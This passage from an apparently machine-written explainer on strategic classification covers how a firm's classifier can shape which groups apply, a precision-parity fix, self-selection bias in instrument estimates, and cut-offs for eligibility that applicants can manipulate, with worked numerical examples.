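These long-run results depend on an unusual rule. The college never looks at how its students do, so it rewards whatever its selected applicants already have. A college that learned from outcomes might not put more weight on the test. The basic problem would remain, because two places can't go to everyone who reaches last year's threshold. In the earlier hiring example, applicants who follow the advice to get a degree still become more qualified, but they aren't guaranteed a job.

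### Who applies at all

The models so far take the pool of applicants as given. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) lets people decide whether to apply. A firm screens applicants with a classifier. Those who pass take an accurate test, such as a trial period, and the firm hires everyone found to be qualified. A job is worth 1 and the test costs the applicant c. The firm publishes the classifier's *precision* for each group of applicants, which is the share of those passing the screen who are qualified.

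Applicants pay c only if they pass the screen, and they then get the job with a probability equal to the precision, so people apply if their group's precision is at least c. The firm can therefore determine which groups apply through its choice of classifier. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if the share of qualified people is below c in every group, and the classifier can treat groups differently, the firm is most accurate when it attracts only the group whose members are easiest to classify.

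One test used simulated applicants from US census data, with four racial groups and a cost of 0.7. A standard classifier was 85.2% accurate on the people who applied, and on average three of the four groups applied. A classifier trained to anticipate who would apply was 91.1% accurate, but on average only 1.1 groups applied. High accuracy on applicants is therefore a poor sign that a rule is good, because a firm can achieve it by discouraging people who are hard to judge.

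Horowitz and colleagues propose requiring the firm to pass the same share of every group. A group's precision is then

overall precision × (share qualified in the group / share qualified overall).

If overall precision is 0.6 and 24% of people are qualified, a group with 30% qualified has a precision of 0.75 and applies, while a group with 20% qualified has a precision of 0.5 and doesn't. The firm can no longer choose an arbitrary group. A regulator could bring in the second group by subsidising its testing costs, but the requirement alone doesn't bring in more people. In the census test, only 0.6 groups applied on average when the firm trained its classifier to approximate the requirement.

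The instrument method can also fail when the rule affects who applies, even at a college that admits everyone. In the earlier calculation with two family backgrounds, the college raised its SAT weight by 0.2 and correctly found that SAT scores have no effect. Suppose the higher weight had discouraged a tenth of the poor students from applying. Average O among applicants would have risen by 0.02, and the same equations would have given an estimate that 100 SAT points raise the college average by 0.08. Choosing the weights at random doesn't prevent this error, because the weights change who is in the data. A college could check for it by comparing the number and background of applicants under each rule.

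People can also change their records to qualify for a programme that won't help them. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* gives the example of a subsidised credit-building programme for people who are likely to benefit from it. Applicants can improve their credit records by becoming authorised users of someone else's card, without changing their finances or how much the programme would help them.

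If the lender requires a predicted benefit of at least k, everyone whose true benefit is at least k − ρ gets a loan, where ρ is the largest improvement in the record that a person would find worth making. When ρ is the same for everyone, the lender can announce k = ρ and lend to exactly the people who would benefit. This is the same solution as raising the threshold from 100 books to 149, and it still works here.

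A single cut-off can't correct for two values of ρ. In the paper's example, ρ is 0.90 for people who can change their records easily and 0.35 for those who can't. A cut-off of 0.90 keeps out everyone the programme would harm, but people in the second group then need a true benefit of at least 0.55 to get in. A cut-off of 0.625 lets in some people in the first group who would be harmed, but excludes fewer in the second who would benefit. If the groups are the same size and benefits are spread evenly, the lower cut-off halves the total loss. Separate cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.35 would eliminate the loss, provided the lender can tell which group each person belongs to and is allowed to treat the groups differently.
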